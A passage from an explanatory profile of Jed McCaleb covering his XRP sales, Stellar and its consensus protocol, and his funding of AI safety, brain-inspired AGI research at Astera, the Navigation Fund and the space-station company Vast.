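On 4 January 2018 XRP reached $3.31, which made the 5.3 billion worth about $17.5 billion. Estimates of McCaleb's wealth at the time reached about $20 billion, but he could never have turned it into cash. He could sell no more than 0.75% of trading volume, and selling billions of XRP would have crashed the price anyway. In his biggest quarter up to spring 2020 he sold about $36 million worth, according to The Block's *Ripple co-founder Jed McCaleb has sold over $175 million worth of XRP* (2020).

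By May 2020 he had sold 819 million XRP under the new terms for just over $175 million. He told The Block that the sales had "no impact on the market". That claim is hard to verify, though selling 1.5% of the volume each day would do far less damage than the 2014 announcement did.

He sold the last of his XRP in July 2022. Leonidas Hadjiloizou, who tracked the sales, calculated that they brought in a total of $3.09 billion plus 708 bitcoins, according to The Informer Post. That means more than nine tenths of the money came in the last two years or so. If he had about 4.5 billion XRP left in May 2020, he would have needed to sell it at an average price of about 65 cents, which seems plausible because XRP traded above that for much of 2021.

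The agreements therefore made McCaleb much richer. In 2014, when his whole share was worth tens of millions of dollars on paper, he wanted to sell as quickly as possible. Ripple made him wait, to protect the price, and he ended up with about a hundred times as much. Ripple's blog post fairly describes him as an "accidental billionaire".

In March 2026 Forbes estimated his fortune at about $3.9 billion, in an article reposted on QOSHE as *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026). His XRP sales explain most of that, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, since the $3.09 billion from the sales is before taxes, gifts and spending on his other ventures.

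### Stellar and its giveaways

McCaleb launched Stellar with Joyce Kim, a former lawyer, on 31 July 2014. Like Ripple, it was a network for sending money across borders in any currency, with its own currency for fees and as a bridge between the others. The Stellar Development Foundation, which Kim first ran as executive director, had no shareholders. Stripe lent it $3 million and received 2 billion stellars, as the currency was then called, or 2% of the 100 billion in existence. (It became the lumen, or XLM, in 2015.)

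The foundation planned to give away 95% of the currency and keep 5% for its costs. Half of the total was for individuals who signed up, a quarter for nonprofits working with people without banking services, and a fifth for holders of bitcoin and XRP. To make it harder to claim several shares, the foundation asked those who signed up to connect a Facebook account. By January 2015 Stellar had about 3 million registered accounts, but the stellars in circulation were worth only about $15 million.

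Giving away that much money proved difficult. By November 2019, built-in inflation of 1% a year had raised the total supply to 105 billion lumens, and the foundation still held about 85 billion. It decided it could not put so many to good use and destroyed 55 billion of them. That left 50 billion, of which the foundation held about 30 billion.

Five years after Stellar's launch, its foundation still held about 60% of the currency, a concentration similar to the one McCaleb had left behind at Ripple. But unlike Ripple, the foundation has no owners, so its lumens can't make shareholders rich. The Observer questioned early on whether the foundation would qualify as a tax-exempt charity, and it does not have that status.

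### The fork and the new protocol

Stellar's first version used a modified form of Ripple's method for reaching agreement between servers. On the night of 2 December 2014 its servers failed to agree and the ledger forked, or split in two. Most servers followed one version for a few hours and then switched to the other, which wiped out the payments recorded only on the first. The foundation re-entered most of them, but could not do so where the sender had already spent the money on the second version. It then ran the network from a single validating server while it worked on a replacement. The foundation blamed weaknesses in the design inherited from Ripple. Ripple rejected this and said its own network was unaffected.

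David Mazières, the Stanford computer scientist who had co-invented the Kademlia design behind Overnet, published the replacement, the Stellar Consensus Protocol, in April 2015. Stellar switched to it that November. Each server still chooses which others to trust, but it does so by selecting one or more "quorum slices", groups of servers whose agreement is enough for it to accept a decision. A quorum is a set of servers that contains at least one complete slice for every member, so it can reach a decision without any server outside it.

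Mazières illustrates this with four servers, A, B, C and D. A's only slice is A, B and C. The only slice for each of the other three is B, C and D. A, B and C aren't a quorum, because B and C won't agree to anything without D. B, C and D are a quorum, since each of them has its whole slice in the group. The only quorum that includes A is all four servers. Both quorums contain B, C and D, so they can't approve contradictory payments as long as those servers are honest.

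Now suppose that A and B trust only each other, and so do C and D. Each pair is then a quorum, and the two quorums have no server in common. A and B could accept Alice's payment to Bob while C and D accept her payment to Carol, and no voting procedure could prevent it.

Mazières's main contribution was to work out exactly when agreement is safe. Any two quorums must overlap, even after removing the servers that lie or malfunction. His protocol is safe whenever this is true, even if no two servers trust the same group. Ripple's original design had a fixed 80% threshold and a looser requirement that the lists be similar. But Mazières couldn't make people choose good slices, so Stellar also depends on its users trusting some of the same servers.

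When a server can't find a quorum that agrees, it waits. A network with too many servers offline therefore stops instead of splitting. This happened in May 2019, when Stellar halted for about an hour. For payments, a halt is better than a split, because people can send their money later, whereas a split can reverse payments they thought they had received. By 2024 the network had 77 validating servers, and the foundation ran three of them.

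### Lightyear and McCaleb's role now

In May 2017 McCaleb launched Lightyear, a company that sold services built on Stellar to banks and payment firms, which the nonprofit wasn't set up to do. That October it began working with IBM on payments between countries in the South Pacific. In September 2018 Lightyear bought Chain, a company that built ledgers for financial institutions, and the merged business took the name Interstellar.

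Sources disagree about McCaleb's title at Stellar. Press articles from 2017 and 2018 call him chief technology officer, and some biographies still do. But chief architect is better supported, since the foundation used that title in 2019 and The Block used it in 2020. CriptoNoticias also lists him as a board member. The chief architect title probably overstates his day-to-day involvement, since he told Forbes in 2026 that he had stepped back from cryptocurrency, and he spends several days a week at his space company.

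Stellar is still running in 2026. Early on it looked for partners that served people without bank accounts, such as microfinance lenders in Nigeria. Its best-known users now include large financial companies. The asset manager Franklin Templeton has used Stellar since 2021 to record who owns shares in a US mutual fund, and in 2022 the money-transfer firm MoneyGram began letting customers exchange cash for digital dollars on the network. Users of both services hold dollars or fund shares and need lumens mostly to pay the small transaction fees.

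## What has he funded in AI, science and space?

McCaleb makes his largest research commitments through the Astera Institute, which has promised more than $1.6 billion over ten years for neuroscience and AI. He has also put roughly $1 billion into the space-station company Vast, and he finances the Navigation Fund, whose main causes are now climate change, farm animals and criminal justice. He began giving to AI research years before his XRP sales made him a billionaire.

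### The early AI money

By January 2014, about seven months after he stopped working at Ripple, McCaleb had given XRP worth roughly $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*. At the exchange rate of the time, the gift was the largest single donation in MIRI's history, and MIRI (2014) expected it to help fund the start of a full-time research team. MIRI offered to sell some of the XRP to its supporters because it held more than it wanted. That May, McCaleb's plan to sell his own XRP crashed the price, causing losses for any supporters who had bought some and still held it.

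MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits him with $773,137 in all, including matching funds his gifts attracted. He also became an adviser to MIRI. In *Jed McCaleb on Why MIRI Matters*, a guest post apparently from late 2015, he predicted that human-level AI would arrive "much sooner than we've fathomed". He argued that as AI became more capable, people would need ways to check its decisions and goals, and that a nonprofit could work on this without having to make money.

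OpenAI, then also a nonprofit, named him among its new donors in February 2018. In September 2023 Astera led a $200 million investment round in Imbue, a company training AI models to reason and write code. MIRI worked on the theory of safe AI, whereas OpenAI and Imbue were building more capable systems, so he was now funding AI progress as well as safety.

In 2026 McCaleb told Forbes that crypto was "in some sense, a big detour". He said that he had wanted to work on AI "the whole time" but got the chance only after stepping back from crypto. The dates partly support this. His interest predates the AI boom, although the known gifts don't go back to his years at Mt. Gox and Ripple. He also had a chance to switch to AI when he left Ripple in 2013, but he started another digital currency instead. He couldn't have paid for a large laboratory then, however, and the money he now spends on AI came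 from crypto.

### Astera

McCaleb founded Astera in 2020 with Seemay Chou, a biologist and former professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who also runs the company Arcadia Science. Astera's AGI program, Obelisk, has looked to brains from the start for principles that current AI lacks. Astera also supports a few independent fellows for several years at a time, including Randy O'Reilly, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who builds computer models of how different parts of the brain learn.

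Astera makes grants, hires researchers, runs competitions and invests in companies. It invests because a grant, in its words, loses "100% of our capital 100% of the time", while an investment sometimes returns money that Astera can spend again. But a company also has to satisfy its other investors, who may not want what a charity wants.

On 23 February 2026, McCaleb and Chou announced a reorganisation of Astera in *Sharpening Astera's focus*. They separated the foundation, which handles money and administration, from technical divisions that run "semi-independently like start-ups", each under a leader with roughly a chief executive's authority. McCaleb is chief executive for neuroscience and AGI, and Chou is president of the foundation. They also narrowed Astera's interests to biological and artificial intelligence and the use of AI in the life sciences.

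The life-sciences work includes the Diffuse Project, which studies how proteins move. According to Moss (2026), in *Astera Partnering with the National Science Foundation to Support Open Science*, Astera promised up to $20 million in July 2026 to a network of automated laboratories on which the US National Science Foundation is spending $380 million. Astera will help the 20 recipients share their results.

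### Reading and writing the brain

The neuroscience program came first, on 10 December 2025, when Astera (2025) committed "$600M+ over the next decade" to research under Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist known for working out how neurons represent faces and objects. Tsao's team hypothesizes that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic elements and rules for combining them, as we build sentences from words. If so, someone who knew the elements and rules could compose a new experience in an animal's brain.

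To test this, the team will first record from large numbers of neurons while animals see and do many things, and look for the code. Forbes describes plans to give mice tiny brain implants and have them perform tasks such as running a maze, and to extend the experiments to monkeys and people. Next, the researchers will write patterns of activity into the brain and check whether the patterns have the predicted effect. For example, they might give a mouse the route through a maze it has never seen.

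If the mouse then took the right turns, this would be much better evidence than recordings alone. A recording can show that a pattern of activity and a perception occur together, but writing the pattern into the brain tests whether it causes the perception. The experiment is still a plan, and Astera acknowledges that the idea of basic elements is still a hypothesis.

### The AGI program

On 25 February 2026, McCaleb announced "over $1 billion in committed resources over the coming decade" for AGI research, in addition to the $600 million for neuroscience (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). Dileep George came from Google DeepMind to lead the AGI work. He had earlier co-founded Numenta, which developed a theory of how the outer layer of the brain learns, and Vicarious, whose software became known for solving CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that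 websites use to keep out bots.

George told Forbes he hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026. An average of $100 million a year would come to more than $3 million per researcher, which leaves plenty for computing. Still, he can't match the pay at OpenAI and the large technology companies, so he is looking for people who care about the mission. He thinks philanthropy suits the work because a start-up has to keep producing demonstrations to raise more money.

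Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who also came from DeepMind, leads one of the first projects, which is to build world models that can plan at several levels of detail. A world model predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. If a task takes 12 moves, with ten options for each, there are a trillion possible sequences to search. If the system can divide the task into four stages of three moves, with ten broad options for each stage, it has only 10,000 broad plans to compare. Once it has picked one, it has 1,000 sequences of moves to search for each stage, for a total of 14,000 possibilities. People seem to plan this way too. Someone flying from Boston to Tokyo chooses the flights first and thinks about which door to use only at the airport. The difficulty is getting a system to learn useful stages for itself.

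### Would brain-like AI be better?

McCaleb's main objection to current AI research is that it concentrates on transformers, the neural-network design behind today's leading language models, which learn largely by predicting the next piece of text. He told Forbes that transformers are "probably just doing one aspect" of intelligence, and that planning, decision-making and motivation are still missing. In the February announcement he wrote that current systems "can't handle long-range planning", don't learn continuously from experience, need enormous amounts of data and often fail in unfamiliar situations.

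McCaleb's claim about planning now looks wrong. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A model can't do more than three days' worth of skilled work without keeping track of a goal through many steps. The tasks are mostly software, so models may plan less well in other fields, but McCaleb didn't limit his claim to particular fields.

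His point about data is stronger, because METR's test doesn't measure how much training data a model needed to do the task. People learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. Brains are clearly more efficient in some way, and it would be worth understanding how even if transformers reach AGI first.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Forbes that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" rather than a single sweeping one. A learning method borrowed from neuroscience could be one of them, so he and McCaleb disagree mainly about whether researchers need to start over. Altman has a commercial interest in saying they don't, but METR's results so far support him.

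McCaleb's best argument is that nearly all the commercial money is going into one approach. He worries that the field will get stuck in a "local minimum", a design that no small change can improve although a very different one would be better. He could be right even if transformers keep improving, and this risk is a good reason for a philanthropist to fund other approaches. But those approaches are attracting more money than they used to. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has raised $1 billion for AMI, a new laboratory that works on world models.

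McCaleb also thinks brain-like AI would be safer, because there would be "a better chance we can understand it". This is less convincing, because neuroscientists don't understand the brain well, which is why Astera is spending $600 million on it. An artificial network is in some ways easier to study, since researchers can read every number inside it, change one and run it again. McCaleb's argument works if Tsao's team finds the brain's code and George's team then builds AI that uses it. Even then, people could understand how the AI worked and still have reason to distrust its goals.

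### Safety work and open publication

Astera funds some research on these problems. Steven Byrnes, a physicist and Astera fellow, studies AGI safety, mainly by thinking about neuroscience and algorithms. He has argued that AI that learns the way the brain does would be dangerous by default. People care about one another partly because of innate drives, which nobody yet knows how to write into a program. Astera deserves credit for supporting someone so much less optimistic than McCaleb about brain-like AI.

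Simplex is Astera's largest safety effort, according to the institute's *AI Safety*. It is trying to develop a theory of how artificial and biological networks organise information internally. In 2024 its founders, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, and several colleagues published *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer to predict sequences from a process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each state. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, they can be drawn as a point in a triangle, so the researchers could work out in advance what pattern the points should form. They found that pattern in the transformer's internal activity.

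The network had therefore learned something about the process behind the data, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol. This was a toy problem, but it suggests that "just" predicting may involve more than McCaleb allows.

Astera's concern for safety is also in tension with its commitment to openness. McCaleb wrote that AGI research benefits more from many groups sharing in it than from "locking insights away". Astera refuses to pay for journal publication and promises to release everything it funds. Tsao's team will publish only outside traditional journals, which Astera hopes will lead the team to share results faster and more fully. But Astera says on its safety page that it considers possible harms before releasing code or results. If it decides a result is too dangerous to publish, it will have to break its promise to release everything.

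If George's team found a way for AI to learn from a hundredth of the data and Astera published it, companies with far more computing power could use it at once. AGI might then arrive sooner, before anyone has solved the safety problems that McCaleb himself acknowledges. Openness also helps safety, because outsiders can check published work. If Astera discovered that one brain-like approach was especially risky, other researchers would want to see the evidence before abandoning it. These are good reasons to publish safety findings, but much weaker reasons to publish methods for making AI more capable.

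### The Navigation Fund

Chou chairs the Navigation Fund's board, David Coman-Hidy is president and Andrea Gunn is executive vice president, according to the 2024 tax filing summarised in Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund*. O'Reilly, the Astera fellow, sat on the board until July 2024.

At its launch, the fund had five causes: safe AI, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform, open science and climate change. It was hiring a program officer for each except farm animal welfare. Its plans for AI went little further than to "explore opportunities" to make AI beneficial.

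It is often unclear how much of the money was meant for AI. According to the EA Forum, the fund aimed to give away $20 million a year across all its causes, but the title of the 2023 post it cites describes $20 million a year for AI safety alone. The first version is more likely, because a new fund with five causes is unlikely to have reserved that much for the one it was still exploring.

By February 2026 the fund was giving more than $60 million a year, according to its home page, *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems*. The only causes listed there were climate change, farm animal welfare and criminal justice. The fund doesn't seem to have explained publicly when or why it dropped AI. The most likely reason is that Astera already covered it. That would fit how the fund handled open science. It closed that program, and the work continues at Astera, according to Grantable's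 *Open Science Grants*.

Some grant directories are out of date. Granted AI's *Navigation Fund* still lists funding for "AI Safety and Governance", but the description below, copied from the fund's own site, lists the three current causes and some work on nuclear safety. The fund mostly invites organisations to apply, so that others don't waste time on applications with no real chance.

The fund still supports a little AI-related work. In 2026 it was one of three backers of *Request for Proposals for AI x Animals*, a call for projects on AI and animals whose organisers thought they could usefully spend around $500,000. That sum is less than 1% of what the fund gives away in a year.

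### The Giving Pledge

In 2025 McCaleb and Chou signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by wealthy people to give away most of their money. It isn't legally binding, but their existing plans would fulfil much of it. Astera's two large commitments come to at least $1.6 billion, and ten years of grants from the Navigation Fund at the current rate would add $600 million. Together these amount to more than half of McCaleb's fortune, which Forbes values at $3.9 billion. The comparison is rough, because some of the money may already belong to the two organisations rather than to him.

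### Vast

McCaleb's funding of Vast is an investment rather than a gift, because Vast is a business. When he started it in 2021, he planned to delay taking outside money "for as long as possible", he told Payload, a space-industry publication, and he did so for about five years. TBPN Digest's *Vast Space raises $500M for Haven-1, the world's first commercial space station* (2026) puts his own spending at over $900 million. Foust (2026), in SpaceNews, reports that Vast had invested more than $1 billion by March 2026, with McCaleb as its funder. Either figure averages more per year than Astera has committed to AI and neuroscience combined.

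In 2023 McCaleb bought Launcher, a small rocket company. Its founder, Max Haot, is now Vast's chief executive, and McCaleb remains board chair. On 5 March 2026 Vast announced its first large outside investment, $300 million in shares and $200 million in debt. The investors included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the camera maker Nikon and McCaleb himself, according to *Vast raises $500 million to keep developing 'Haven' private space stations* (Wall, 2026).

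Vast wants to replace the International Space Station, which NASA plans to retire at the end of 2030. It is starting with Haven-1, a single module that would carry four people for about two weeks. Cozzi reports in *Vast Space* that the launch has slipped from 2025 to 2026 and then to early 2027. If all goes well, the first module of the much larger Haven-2 will follow in 2028.

McCaleb's long-term aim is for billions of people to live in space. Because weightlessness is bad for the body, Vast hopes to build spinning stations, where the floor would push on people's feet as the ground does on Earth. The push increases with distance from the centre and with the square of the rotation speed. A floor five metres from the centre would have to turn about five and a half times a minute to match the Moon's gravity. To match Earth's at a gentler two turns a minute, the floor would have to be about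 224 metres from the centre. Vast plans to run a first test at the end of Haven-1's life by spinning the empty station to produce lunar gravity.

Vast's Haven Demo, a small uncrewed spacecraft, tested systems for Haven-1 from November 2025 until it burned up as planned on 4 February 2026. In October 2026 the company still intended to launch Haven-1 in 2027, according to collectSPACE's *You can now own an artifact from Vast's Haven space station testbed* (2026). NASA has chosen Vast to run a private astronaut mission to the International Space Station, no earlier than summer 2027.

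Vast's prospects depend heavily on governments. Haot said in February 2026 that the company's projections for the next five years included "close to zero dollars" from business such as manufacturing drugs in orbit, a popular argument for private stations. Vast is counting mostly on NASA and other space agencies, and NASA's competition to replace the International Space Station was running late. In September 2026 Vast started a lunar division to develop products for NASA's Moon Base program, according to Aviation Week's *Vast Starts Lunar Division In Pursuit Of NASA Moon Base Business*.
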